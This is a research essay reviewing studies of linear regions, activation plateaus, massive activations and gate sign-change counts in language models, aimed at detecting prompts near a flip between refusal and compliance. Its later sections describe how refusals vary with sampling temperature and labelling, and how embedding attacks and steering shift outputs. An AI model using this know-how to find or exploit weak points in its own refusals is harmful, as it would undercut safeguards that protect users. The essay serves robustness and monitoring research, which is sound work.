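The walls between a language model's top-token predictions are exactly flat in the space of final vectors, because the last step computes each vocabulary token's score as a linear function of the final vector. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) uses this to divide the space into a power diagram with one cell per token. If W₁ and W₂ are the weight vectors of the two leading tokens, the distance from the final vector to the wall between them is the difference in their scores divided by ‖W₁ − W₂‖. The paper also breaks the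 earlier layers down into piecewise linear operators, but these can only approximate a layer with smooth or gated units. The distance in the final space also doesn't show how far the prompt would have to change to move the final vector that far.

### Expert routing adds jumps

In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. When one expert replaces another among those selected, the output jumps, whereas crossing a ReLU boundary changes only the slope. Suppose the router uses two experts with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and a third expert overtakes the second. If the second expert outputs 2 and the third outputs 5 for some entry, that entry jumps by 0.4 × (5 − 2) = 1.2.

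These are true boundaries, and probably better candidates for sudden changes in behavior than a GELU gate passing through zero. The ordinary count doesn't handle them well, because if two points of the frame go to different experts, they pass through different units and have no common gates whose signs can be compared. Router switches need a separate count, preferably weighted by the size of the jump.

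### A ball around a prompt contains almost no prompts

Even a perfect measure of bending would describe the whole embedding space, but users can only reach the points that correspond to tokens. In GPT-2, a 20-token prompt corresponds to 20 × 768 = 15,360 numbers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about a million other prompts differ from it in a single token. The distance to each one is the distance between the embeddings of the original token and its replacement. A ball around the original prompt with a radius smaller than the shortest of these distances contains no other 20-token prompt. Adding or removing a token changes how many numbers describe the prompt, so the new prompt is in a different space.

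In the prompt "How do I kill a process?", replacing "kill" with "stop" keeps the meaning, while replacing "process" with "neighbor" turns it into a request that a model should refuse. If each of these words is one token, each replacement is a single jump in embedding space, and a small ball around the original prompt contains neither new prompt. The number of regions in that ball therefore doesn't directly show how the model responds to either one.

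A flip inside the ball shows that the answer is sensitive to tiny shifts of the embeddings, but perhaps no text produces the shift that causes it. Even if nothing changes inside the ball, a rewording whose embeddings lie far outside it can still flip the answer. Prompts in densely folded neighborhoods may still tend to be more sensitive to rewording. Humayun and colleagues didn't test this, since they probed their GPT model only in embedding space.

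A random frame also hardly covers the directions from one token's embedding to another's. Counting along a straight line between two equal-length prompts would be more relevant, although the points in between still aren't text.

It may be better to place the frame at the final token's internal vector in some middle layer, because these vectors lie in the same space whatever the prompt's length. Researchers could collect rewordings, measure how far apart their vectors are, and choose the frame's radius and directions to match. But a frame with 25 directions takes 50 runs of the network. With 50 good rewordings, researchers could use the same number of runs to test each rewording directly and see whether the first token of the reply changes.

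## Do jumps in a language model's output coincide with many region boundaries?

Gate signs track the bends of a transformer only roughly. But if many gates change sign wherever the output changes abruptly, counting sign changes could still find those places without exact linear regions. To check this, researchers move step by step from one prompt's internal vector to another's and record how the output and the gate signs change.

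### Region boundaries between meanings

Black and colleagues call linear regions polytopes, and their "polytope lens" predicts more region boundaries between inputs with different meanings than between inputs with similar ones. One reason is the folding argument from the first section. Another is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property such as "contains a car wheel", which the network represents as a direction in its internal space. With more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature slightly activates others. A ReLU removes this interference as long as it stays below the unit's threshold, so boundaries between features help keep them apart.

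They tested the prediction on InceptionV1, an image classifier. For each pair of images, they counted the units that were on for one image and off for the other, then divided by the distance between the images' internal vectors to get a density of boundaries. Without this division, images of different classes would have more boundaries between them just because they are further apart. In the trained network, the density was slightly higher between images of different classes than between images of the same class, as mentioned in the first section, and this difference grew toward the output. An untrained network didn't show this difference.

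Part of the gap could still come from distance. In a layer of random units without biases, the share of units that differ between two vectors is, on average, the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. Two vectors of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees are 1 apart, and 33% of the units differ. At 90 degrees they are 1.41 apart and 50% differ, which is 35% per unit of distance. The density is 6% higher for the second pair, even though the layer was not trained to separate the vectors. The untrained network may be a poor control for this, because there is little reason to expect it to place images of different classes further apart than images of the same class.

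Black and colleagues also followed curved paths between the vectors of two images and estimated the density at each point from 150 random points nearby. On one path between different classes, the density was highest in the middle, where the predicted class changed several times, but they call this trend relatively weak. The average density over 200 paths also rose in the middle in early layers, which they attribute to the path leaving the range of typical internal vectors. In later layers, the average density varied less along the path.

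Another experiment produced a peak in density that had little to do with the predicted class. Shrinking an image's internal vector toward zero made the density peak about halfway. The density also peaked when the experiment started from random noise, though not in an untrained network. A high density can therefore come from a trained network's general layout.

These density measurements all come from an image model. For the language model GPT-2, Black and colleagues only grouped internal vectors and on/off codes by similarity and examined some directions in one layer. If region boundaries generally marked changes of meaning, a direction that crosses many of them might mean different things at different distances from zero. Those directions mostly kept a single meaning, which is an early hint that many region boundaries in a language model make little difference.

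### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, followed such paths in language models. They used Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on prompts A and B, and save each prompt's internal vector at the last token after the first layer.
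2. Run prompt A again, but replace its saved vector with a mixture A + α(B − A), where α is the share that comes from B.
3. Measure how far this moves the last token's vector after the final layer.
4. Repeat for 50 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1, and divide every distance by the distance at α = 1.

If the output changes steadily, the result is a straight line from 0 to 1. The smallest Qwen2 model gave roughly this line for similar prompts, such as two sentences about an old book that end in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". Dissimilar prompts gave a different curve. For one pair, which began "The house at the end of the street was" and continued with either "very" or "in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The gap between the scores of the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar curve, so the model's predictions also jumped.

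Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions, and other researchers call them activation plateaus. In *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks*, Nonaka (2026) defines a plateau as the connected set of points around an internal vector where the output stays within a chosen distance of that vector's output. A larger distance gives a larger plateau, so a plateau has no exact edge, unlike a linear region.

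To test whether the pattern was general, Janiak and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The median curve was sharper in larger models. It was nearly straight in models with random weights and became sharper during training. This sharpening leveled off earlier in the smaller OLMo model than in the larger one. Maps of flat slices through three internal vectors showed smooth color gradients before training and distinct patches with increasingly sharp edges later. Some patches seemed to split, so training may both create new regions and sharpen the edges of old ones.

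They report similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not for Gemma, and they don't explain the difference. When they mixed the vectors after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump.

They interpret the regions as differences in meaning, but the last token may explain much of the pattern. The slope would be 1 everywhere if the change were spread evenly over the 49 steps. In Qwen2-0.5B, pairs whose steepest slope stayed below 1.2 consistently had the same last token, even when the rest of the text was unrelated. Pairs whose steepest slope was above 10, meaning that more than a fifth of the total change fell within one step, had different last tokens. This makes sense because after one layer a token's vector still depends mostly on the token itself, and the rest of the run uses prompt A's context. "Mist" and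 "dust" are different tokens too, but they play nearly the same role in the sentence.

### One jump, hundreds of gates

Janiak and colleagues then compared stable regions with linear regions. In the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B, they counted the gates whose sign differed between the two ends of the path. Typically, hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gates differed, while the output jumped once. They conclude that stable regions are much larger than linear regions and contain many of them.

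If so, most region boundaries have little effect on behavior by themselves. But the comparison doesn't establish that a raw count of them is mostly noise, because it includes only the two ends of the path. Suppose 1,000 gates change sign over the 49 steps. If the changes are spread evenly, about 20 occur at every step, and the count doesn't help to locate the jump. If two occur at each ordinary step and 904 at the jump, the jump is easy to locate from the count. Comparing only the ends gives the same total in both cases.

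The flat stretches are a reason to expect the second case. The vector after the last layer hardly moves there, so the last layer's input probably hardly moves either. If so, few of that layer's gates can change sign in the flat stretches, and most of the sign changes must happen at the jump.

A large total is also unsurprising, because two unrelated inputs would differ in about half of the 4,864 signs if every gate were equally likely to be positive or negative. Janiak and colleagues point out that the number of signs that differ between the two ends is only a weak lower bound on the number of boundaries crossed. It covers one layer out of 24 and misses any gate that changes sign and then changes back.

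### Gate changes at each step

The decisive measurement compares the gate changes at each step with the output change at that step. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) made this comparison in *Activation plateaus*, using GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers and GELU units. They gradually rotated the last token's vector from one prompt's value to the other's. At each step, they counted the gates in each layer that had changed sign since the previous step and divided that count by the distance the layer's MLP input had moved.

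For a pair of prompts with plateaus, they report a "medium-sized jump" in density where the output jumped. This density peak appeared fairly consistently across layers and nowhere else on the path. A pair whose output changed steadily had no such peak. So in this model, region boundaries are denser where the output changes abruptly, as Black and colleagues predicted and as the reports of region migration in classifiers would suggest.

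Dividing by distance makes this a strict test. The number of gates that change sign at a step is the density of boundaries in the layer's input space times the distance the input moves, and both increase at the jump. If the input moves 10 times as far as usual and the density doubles, 20 times as many gates change sign. With a frame of points placed at an early layer, the count in later layers would reflect both increases. The raw count should therefore peak more sharply at a jump than the density does.

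This also weakens the case for counting. In the example, most of the peak comes from how far the later vectors move, which can be measured in the same runs without looking at any gates. Counting the boundaries shows only one more thing, that their density doubles.

Shinkle and Heimersheim also tested which parts of the model produce the plateaus. When they held the attention outputs fixed at their average along the path, the curves changed little. When they did the same to the MLP outputs, the plateaus disappeared completely. Attention could in principle produce such jumps, since softmax can switch quickly from one token to another, but in GPT-2 Large they seem to come mostly from the MLPs, so gates are a sensible place to look for their cause.

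The plateaus emerge gradually from layer to layer. The MLPs' outputs are most sensitive to their inputs at the jump, and Shinkle and Heimersheim explain the jump's sharpness by these sensitivities multiplying across layers. If each of 35 MLPs stretched the middle of the path 10% more than the rest, the total stretch there would be about 28 times as large as elsewhere on the path (1.1³⁵ ≈ 28). A sharp jump in the output therefore doesn't need a high concentration of region boundaries in any one layer, which fits the medium-sized peak.

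Another possible cause of the peak is that internal vectors become shorter near the jump, as Shinkle and Heimersheim noticed. LayerNorm, the normalization step before each MLP in GPT-2, rescales these vectors, so only their direction affects the gates. A sideways step of 1 turns a vector of length 50 by 1.1 degrees and a vector of length 25 by 2.3 degrees, so about twice as many gates can change sign. If the step sizes were measured before LayerNorm, this effect could explain part of the peak. Plateaus look almost the same in a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm, so repeating the count there would show whether the effect contributes to the peak.

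Nobody appears to have published the same measurement for many prompt pairs or for a larger model. Janiak and colleagues' 1,000 pairs would suit this, since the method needs only the gate signs from runs like those they already made. A larger sample could show how often density peaks without a jump in the output, which matters as much for a detector as how often peaks and jumps coincide.

Even if the count reliably peaks at jumps along each path, comparing counts between prompts might not identify them. Suppose the count doubles at every jump. On a path with 20 changes per ordinary step, a step with 40 stands out. But many boundaries don't affect behavior, and if their number varies so much between prompts that ordinary counts range from 10 to 50, a single count of 40 could come from an ordinary step or a jump.

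### Why the output has plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, had already studied plateaus in GPT-2 small, using random directions instead of paths between prompts. They rotated a real internal vector and compared next-token probabilities before and after. The probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from a random vector with realistic statistics, the probabilities changed immediately.

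They suggested that the model corrects errors. A model that stores features in superposition has to suppress the interference between them before it builds up. A random shift also adds small amounts of many features, so the same mechanism would remove the shift. But a plateau doesn't require superposition. Similar texts usually have similar continuations, so any model that predicts well has to respond similarly to slightly different internal vectors around real text. This explains why plateaus are useful but not how the model produces them.

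Another result from the same post is less certain. Heimersheim and Mendel found that shifting a vector toward another real vector changed the output sooner than shifting it in a random direction, as error correction would predict. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found that this comparison was flawed because the random directions were differences from the original vector, and each shift therefore also removed some of that vector. Heimersheim later added a note to the post expressing less confidence in the result.

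Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, devised a more specific test. If the model suppresses small amounts of every feature, a shift split between two features should have to be larger to leave the plateau than a shift along either one alone. They fitted the plateau's edge with

(a/a₀)^p + (b/b₀)^p = 1,

where a and b are the amounts of shift in the two directions, and a₀ and b₀ are the amounts needed in each direction alone. With p = 2, the edge is an ellipse, and splitting the shift makes no difference once the two directions are on the same scale. With a larger p, an even split has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large.

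In Gemma-2-9B, the average p was 2.42 for directions that represent concepts such as gender or wealth, and 2.03 for random directions. An even split between two concepts therefore has to be about 6% larger, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The difference is small but consistent, and the result for concept directions also held in five other model families. This supports the idea that error correction favors particular features, though it doesn't prove that superposition is the reason. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also found plateaus in a Gemma model, so the exception that Janiak and colleagues reported may depend on the model version or the method. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept the vector's length constant and avoided the last layer, which they describe as atypical.

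Nonaka suggests that plateaus follow partly from continuity, because each layer maps a small enough neighborhood of its input into a small neighborhood of its output. But Nonaka notes that this applies equally to networks with random weights, and Janiak and colleagues found nearly straight curves in those networks. Continuity guarantees that every vector has some plateau around it, but it doesn't guarantee that the plateau is wide or that its edge is sharp.

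The jumps could also mark unnatural inputs, which would be less favorable to the hypothesis. The middle of a path between two prompts corresponds to no real text, so the output jump and the peak in gate changes could both occur because the vectors there are outside the range the model normally processes. Shinkle and Heimersheim raise this possibility themselves, and the slices through image classifiers had the same ambiguity.

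Artificial vectors offer a way to test it. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built them from features found by a sparse autoencoder (a tool for splitting internal vectors into interpretable parts) and reported that they lacked the plateaus of real vectors. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, moved along a circle through two vectors in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B and measured how quickly the output of a block of layers changed. They found a stretch of rapid change, which they call a velocity barrier, between two real vectors but generally not between two artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones. A randomly chosen real pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair 94% to 98% of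 the time, depending on the model.

The paths between artificial vectors lacked these jumps, so unnatural inputs alone probably don't cause them. The barriers seem to separate things that the model treats differently. Finlayson and colleagues interpret the areas around real vectors as basins that attract nearby vectors as they pass through the layers. Artificial vectors inserted into a middle layer gradually came to behave more like real ones, which supports this interpretation. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) similarly describes attractor-like behavior in the lower layers of a language model.

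The basins also correspond to behavior. Along the direction from English to Chinese in Llama, vectors in one basin led to English next tokens and vectors in the other led to Chinese ones. Finlayson and colleagues used this to steer the model, adding a vector to its internal state to change what it writes. They chose the strength separately for each token so that the shifted vector landed in the middle of the Chinese basin. On web text, 6.6% of the next tokens were clearly not Chinese, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength. This modest improvement came from the geometry of the model's internal space, not from examples of good and bad steering.

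Finlayson and colleagues didn't count gates, so the evidence from models of this size covers the jumps but not the region boundaries. These models also use gated units, whose sign changes indicate bending less reliably than those in GPT-2 Large.

### Prompts lie inside the plateaus

The peak in gate changes occurs between prompts, but a warning must come from measurements around a single prompt. If the plateaus in other models are about as wide as those in GPT-2 small, a frame in random directions would need a radius of roughly 0.68 times the vector's length to reach the edge, since turning a vector by 40 degrees moves its tip that far. With a much smaller radius, every frame point stays on the plateau, and the count can warn of a jump only if region boundaries become denser well before the edge. The peak that Shinkle and Heimersheim found was confined to the jump, which suggests that the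 boundaries don't become denser that early.

Some prompts may lie much closer to a jump than others, and a detector should find those. To test whether the count can do this, researchers would have to measure it around many prompts and compare it with each prompt's distance to the nearest jump. Along a path, the count is almost guaranteed to be high close to a jump, because the later vectors move so far there. To detect a nearby jump from a prompt, the count around the prompt would have to be high before those vectors move that far.

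## What happens to the count as language models grow?

The research group EleutherAI released the Pythia family of language models with checkpoints, which are copies saved at intervals during training. In the checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, Fahradyan and colleagues found the pattern mentioned earlier. As massive activations grew, the sign-change count fell, and more of the model's correct predictions stayed correct under an attack that slightly shifts the token embeddings.

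Massive activations are a few entries of a token's internal vector, typically fewer than ten, that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They appear in an early layer, keep roughly the same value through most of the network, and shrink in the last few layers. In Pythia, massive activations grew and the count of local linear regions fell earlier in training than in the small networks. Fahradyan and colleagues suspect this is because Pythia's training set is much larger.

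### Removing the largest entries

Quantities that change together during training may share a cause without affecting one another. Fahradyan and colleagues therefore set the largest entries to zero in two trained models, Pythia 160M and a small GPT-style model trained on Shakespeare's text. As a control, they also zeroed an equal number of randomly chosen entries.

| Model | Entries set to zero | Correct predictions | Predictions the attack left unchanged | Sign-change count |
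|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | none | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| Pythia 160M | six largest | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| Pythia 160M | six random | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |
| Small GPT | none | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.65 |
| Small GPT | four largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.09 |
| Small GPT | four random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.62 |

Zeroing the largest entries raised Pythia's count by 31% and almost quadrupled the small GPT's, while zeroing random entries changed each count by less than 2%. Zeroing the dominant entry also raised an exact count in a small ReLU network, from 3,083 to 4,558 regions in a slice of the last layer's input space.

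This is good evidence that the large entries lower the count. The evidence about robustness is weaker, because the intervention also halved Pythia's accuracy, and a damaged model may be easier to attack for other reasons. Even the intact Pythia 160M kept only 6.6% of its predictions under the attack.

### Why one large entry lowers the count

The explanation starts from the distance between a layer's input x and a unit's boundary, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. Let x_k be the massive entry, w_k the unit's weight on it, and w_rest the unit's other weights. Proposition 3.1 of Fahradyan and colleagues makes two assumptions, both using a number η between 0 and 1:

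- The other entries of x together have a length below η|x_k|.
- For every unit in the layer, |w_k| is greater than η‖w_rest‖.

The other entries can then contribute at most η|x_k|‖w_rest‖ to the total, which is too little to cancel the contribution of x_k. The distance to the boundary is therefore at least

(|x_k| × (|w_k| − η‖w_rest‖) − |b|) / ‖w‖.

Suppose |w_k| = 0.3, ‖w_rest‖ = 1, |b| = 0.2 and η = 0.1. The guaranteed distance is 1.7 when x_k is 10 and 19 when x_k is 100. If x_k is large enough, the frame can't reach any boundary in the layer.

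The second assumption is hard to meet because it must hold for every unit. Suppose a layer reads 768 numbers with random normal weights, and one entry is 100 times as large as the length of the vector formed by the others. The assumption would then hold for only about 78% of the units, because the rest give that entry too little weight. With trained weights, the share could be higher or lower.

Theorem 3.2 extends the argument to whole networks, but only fully connected ReLU networks with residual connections. Each layer in such a network adds only nonnegative numbers to its input, so a large positive entry can't shrink. The theorem also has to allow for the frame stretching at every layer. If each layer can double distances, the frame may be 2,048 times as large when it reaches the twelfth layer.

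The theory leaves out attention and normalization, as Fahradyan and colleagues acknowledge, and normalization changes the explanation considerably. If a vector has 767 entries of size 1 and one of size 1,000, RMSNorm divides it by its root mean square, 36.1, so the large entry becomes 27.7 and the others become 0.028. No entry can exceed √768, or 27.7, after this step, so raising the large entry to 10,000 hardly moves the MLP's input further from a boundary. But it shrinks everything else by another factor of ten, including the spread of the frame's points. The count therefore falls because the frame has become smaller, not because the vector has moved far away.

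*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes the same effect on the vectors themselves, where normalization turns tokens with massive activations into sparse, nearly constant inputs. Learned scaling factors after the normalization can enlarge the small entries again, but these factors are the same for every prompt.

Zeroing the massive entry in the suppression experiment removes it from the root mean square, so normalization no longer shrinks the frame. In the example, the frame becomes 36 times as large, and the count would rise even if every boundary stayed where it was. A better control would replace each massive entry with its average over many inputs, which keeps the vector's size. Fahradyan and colleagues cite earlier work in which this replacement hardly affected performance.

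That result also suggests that massive activations carry little information about the particular prompt. In the MNIST network, the large entries were in different positions for different digits, so each class moved to its own part of the space, with region boundaries between the classes. In language models, the large entries are typically in fixed positions and independent of the input. An entry that is the same for every prompt moves all prompts in the same direction and can lower the count everywhere without placing any boundaries between a refusal and an answer.

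### Comparing two prompts

The count depends on vector size, which can make two equally stable prompts look different. This dependence appears even without training. When Humayun and colleagues moved a frame away from the origin in a random 18-layer network, the count fell for every radius and number of directions they tried.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. Fahradyan and colleagues used 12 directions and a radius of 0.005 for both language models in the table, yet Pythia's count is over 200 times the small GPT's. Pythia has more gates, but a step of 0.005 may also be much larger relative to Pythia's embeddings than to the small GPT's.

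Within one model, the length of a token's vector depends heavily on the token's position. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in the third layer, while vectors at other positions don't jump this way. A frame of fixed radius around the first token's vector then covers about a seventh of the angle it covered before. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports a more extreme imbalance, in which one token's activations are hundreds or thousands of times as large as those of the others.

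Models differ in which tokens have massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes earlier findings that these are usually the first token, punctuation, or words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of". Fahradyan and colleagues found massive activations at every token in Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, but note that Llama 2 doesn't follow this pattern. In a model like Llama 2, adding a period to the end of a prompt could lower the count at the last token, even if it didn't change how the model replies.

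Researchers can easily correct some of this by always placing the frame at the last marker, since chat models put the same markers after every user message. The token is then the same for every prompt, but its distance from the start of the prompt still varies.

A fixed fraction of the typical distance between ordinary prompts' vectors at the same layer and position would be a better radius than a fixed fraction of the vector's length. Massive entries barely differ between prompts, so they nearly cancel out of these distances. Making the radius proportional to the vector's length, as suggested in the section on transformers, removes the dependence on overall scale, but a massive entry can make up nearly all of that length. In the example, the vector's length is about 1,000, while the other 767 entries together have a length of 27.7. A radius of 1% of the vector's length would be 10, more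 than a third of the length of the part that differs between prompts.

Researchers should then check how well the vector's length, its largest entry and the number of tokens predict the corrected count on ordinary prompts. Only the variation these don't explain could indicate a nearby flip.

### Is the robustness real?

Van den Beemt and colleagues found that the robustness that overtrained classifiers gain late in training is largely an artifact of weak attacks and unstable training. They predict that modern architectures, which have residual connections and normalization, won't show this robustness under strong enough attacks. Pythia has both features, so the two papers seem to disagree.

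The two groups tested perturbations of very different sizes, however. Van den Beemt and colleagues mostly allowed changes of 0.06 per pixel. Fahradyan and colleagues used 0.03 for their MNIST network and 0.0025 for ResNet18, which is 24 times smaller than 0.06. A network can withstand the smaller change and fail under the larger one. For language models, Fahradyan and colleagues used 0.01 for the small GPT and 0.001 for Pythia, but these are shifts of embeddings and can't be compared with changes to pixels.

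Fahradyan and colleagues also used a different attack, AutoAttack, which is stronger than the PGD attack behind the original claim. But they ran Square Attack, its one gradient-free component, only on images. Every attack on the language models relied on the gradient, so a misleading gradient could still make a model look robust.

The two failures that van den Beemt and colleagues identified are unlikely in Pythia. Both arise when a network has fitted its training data almost perfectly, whereas Pythia 160M predicts only 41% of next tokens correctly. A simpler artifact is more plausible. If the embeddings grew longer during pretraining, a frame and an attack of fixed size would both become smaller relative to them. The count would then fall and robustness would rise, even if the arrangement of the boundaries stayed the same.

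One could test both possibilities by attacking the same Pythia checkpoints with a gradient-free method, at several strengths relative to the length of the embeddings. The MNIST result needs a separate check because Fahradyan and colleagues trained that network with Adam and squared error, the combination that became unstable in van den Beemt and colleagues' runs. Retraining the network with AMSGrad would show whether massive activations and the falling count also occur when training is stable.

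### Cost, precision and access

According to the dimensions that Janiak and colleagues list, OLMo-7B has 32 layers with 11,008 gates each, or 352,256 gates per token. Covering 25 directions takes 50 runs, which produce 17.6 million signs for a single token. The program needs only two bits per gate, or 88 kilobytes in total, to record whether each gate has been positive and whether it has been negative.

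The computing time depends on where the frame is. If it shifts the embeddings of all the tokens in a 100-token prompt, the 50 runs process 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly as much computation as writing a 5,000-token reply. If it shifts only the last token's vector, the model can reuse its results for the earlier tokens, because later tokens don't affect them. The 50 runs then take about as much computation as 50 extra tokens. A probe still needs far less, because it uses numbers that the model computes anyway.

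The same runs could also give an estimate of each gate's distance to its boundary, even if the boundary is outside the frame. The difference between a gate's values at two opposite frame points, divided by 2r, is the gate's slope in that direction. Averaging the squares of 25 such slopes and multiplying by the number of dimensions estimates the squared length of the gate's gradient, with a typical error of about 28%. The gate's value divided by the gradient's length is then the approximate distance. This works as long as the gate changes almost linearly across the frame.

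Small frames also require precise arithmetic. Large models often run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. A random step of length 0.005 in 4,096 dimensions changes a typical entry by only 0.00008, and rounding erases a change of that size in any entry above about 0.03. In massive activations, rounding can instead make a change far too large. Neighboring bfloat16 numbers between 512 and 1,024 are 4 apart, so a tiny shift that rounds an entry to the next value moves it by 800 times the frame's radius. That can flip gates whose boundaries are far from the frame. Using 32-bit numbers avoids most of these errors but doubles the memory for the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 to 28 gigabytes.

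The count also requires access to the model's weights, or a developer willing to run the count. A text interface doesn't let users submit a shifted embedding or read a gate.

### The largest model so far

The largest language model with a published sign-change count appears to be Pythia 1.4B. Fahradyan and colleagues report the same trend at other sizes in the Pythia family, but show counts only for the 160M and 1.4B models. They also found that massive activations grow with model size in Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. With a fixed radius, this growth would tend to lower the count in larger models, while their additional gates would tend to raise it. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) comes with a public dataset of massive activations across the Pythia family, which could help separate the two effects once someone has counted sign changes at each size.

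Studies of larger models have measured properties other than the count. Janiak and colleagues found sharper stable regions in larger models but counted gates only in their smallest one. In *Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2024) counted linear regions in one-layer toy transformers that approximated a sine wave, and found that more attention heads and longer contexts produced more regions. For Llama 3, they instead measured how many tokens receive substantial attention.

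Balestriero and colleagues computed their gate statistics on models as large as Llama 2 70B, which has seven per layer and 560 in all. These statistics describe the prompt's own vectors, not a neighborhood around them, so they need only one run of the model. Computing them took 0.22 seconds per prompt. At that speed, 50 runs in a row would take about 11 seconds, which is slow for monitoring every message but fast enough to test the count on a few thousand prompts.

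## Where does a model switch between refusing and complying?

To test the sign-change count on a few thousand prompts, researchers need to know how close each prompt is to a flip. This is harder to measure for refusal than for a single next token, because refusal depends on the whole reply, and a model can reply differently to the same prompt each time.

Let p(x) be the probability that the model refuses prompt x. The refusal boundary is where p(x) = ½. To estimate p(x), researchers sample n replies, label each one, and take the share of refusals. The standard error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 0.11 for 20 replies at p = ½, so a prompt on the boundary can easily give anything from 6 to 14 refusals out of 20.

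A prompt can get mixed replies without being borderline. If a model refuses a prompt 95% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 replies won't be a refusal. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sampled 20 replies to each of 876 harmful prompts from four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts had replies with different labels, but only 7% to 12% had fewer than 16 replies with the same label.

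### Labels, temperature and openings

Many replies neither refuse nor fully comply. Larsen used three labels (refuse, partial and comply), and on average 24.9% of prompts received more than one. The figure falls to 17.8% if partial replies count as compliance and to 11.4% if they count as refusals, so more than half of the apparent flips can depend on how researchers classify partial replies.

The labels usually come from another language model, which adds its own errors. Larsen's two judge models agreed on 89% of replies, and most often disagreed about whether a reply was a refusal or partial help. Qwen 2.5 gave the same reply five times to 154 prompts, and for 9 of those prompts, one judge gave the identical replies different labels. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) used two judges from companies other than the model's developer.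 When both judges agreed on a label, a human reader agreed with them 91% of the time.

Sampling temperature can move the boundary. It divides the token scores before the softmax, so a low temperature favors the most likely token and a high one evens out the probabilities. Suppose that at temperature 1, the first token of a reply starts a standard refusal with probability 0.4 and each of six different answers with probability 0.1. The refusal probability is then 0.73 at temperature 0.5 and 0.25 at temperature 2. The same prompt is on the refusing side at temperature 0.5 and on the complying side at temperatures 1 and 2.

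Refusals tend to share an opening. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found that 87 of 91 refusals of harmful prompts by Qwen2.5-7B began with "I'm sorry, but I". They tested seven models on prompts that each model refuses when it always picks the most likely token. At temperature 2, the models still refused 92% of the time on average, but for 15% to 38% of the prompts, depending on the model, at least one of ten replies was a coherent non-refusal. If every prompt had the same 8% chance of a non-refusal, about 57% of prompts would have had at least one, so the non-refusals seem concentrated on a minority of prompts. Larsen, however, found the least compliance at temperature 1, the highest that study tested, and suggests that some of those replies were too incoherent to help.

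Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can avoid sampling. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusal openings, such as "I cannot". If no opening on the list is the beginning of another, the sum is exactly the probability that the reply starts with one of them. The sum misses refusals with unusual openings and counts replies that apologize and then help as refusals. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points out that such sums favor short phrases, and also uses the average log-probability per token of the best-scoring opening. The average makes languages easier to compare, but it is not a probability, so ½ no longer marks the boundary between refusing and complying.

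### Ties between exact texts

The Decision Potential Surface of Liang and colleagues defines a boundary for generated text without any labels. If y₁ and y₂ are the two most probable complete replies to a prompt x, its height at x is

Φ(x) = (log P(y₁|x) − log P(y₂|x))².

If the two replies have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the height is (log 3)² ≈ 1.21. The height is zero on Liang and colleagues' decision boundary, where the two replies are equally likely.

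Nobody can check every possible reply, so they sample K replies and use the two most probable distinct ones. Let R be the difference in log-probability between the most and least probable sampled replies. Their main theorem assumes that the true gap between the top two replies is at most R. It then bounds the error by

2R² × √(log(4/δ) / (2K)),

with probability at least 1 − δ − 2(1 − P₁)^K, where P₁ is the probability of the most probable sampled reply.

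This bound can't hold in general, because it accounts for the chance that a sample misses the most probable reply but not the chance that it misses the second. Suppose the top reply has probability 0.5, the second has 0.001, and a vast number of others have e⁻²⁰ each. A sample of 100 replies misses the second about 90% of the time. The estimated height is then 373 instead of 39, an error of 334. Under the theorem with δ = 0.05, the error should be at most 110 about 95% of the time.

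Another of their theorems avoids this problem. In its simplest case, the estimate is exact if the sample contains the top two replies. But finding a reply of probability 0.001 with 97.5% confidence takes about 3,700 samples, and a long reply can be far less probable.

In their tests, estimates from 10,000 samples had an error below 64 with 90% confidence, compared with an estimate from 20,000 samples. Because the height is a squared difference, an error of 64 could make one of two equally probable replies look about 3,000 times as probable as the other.

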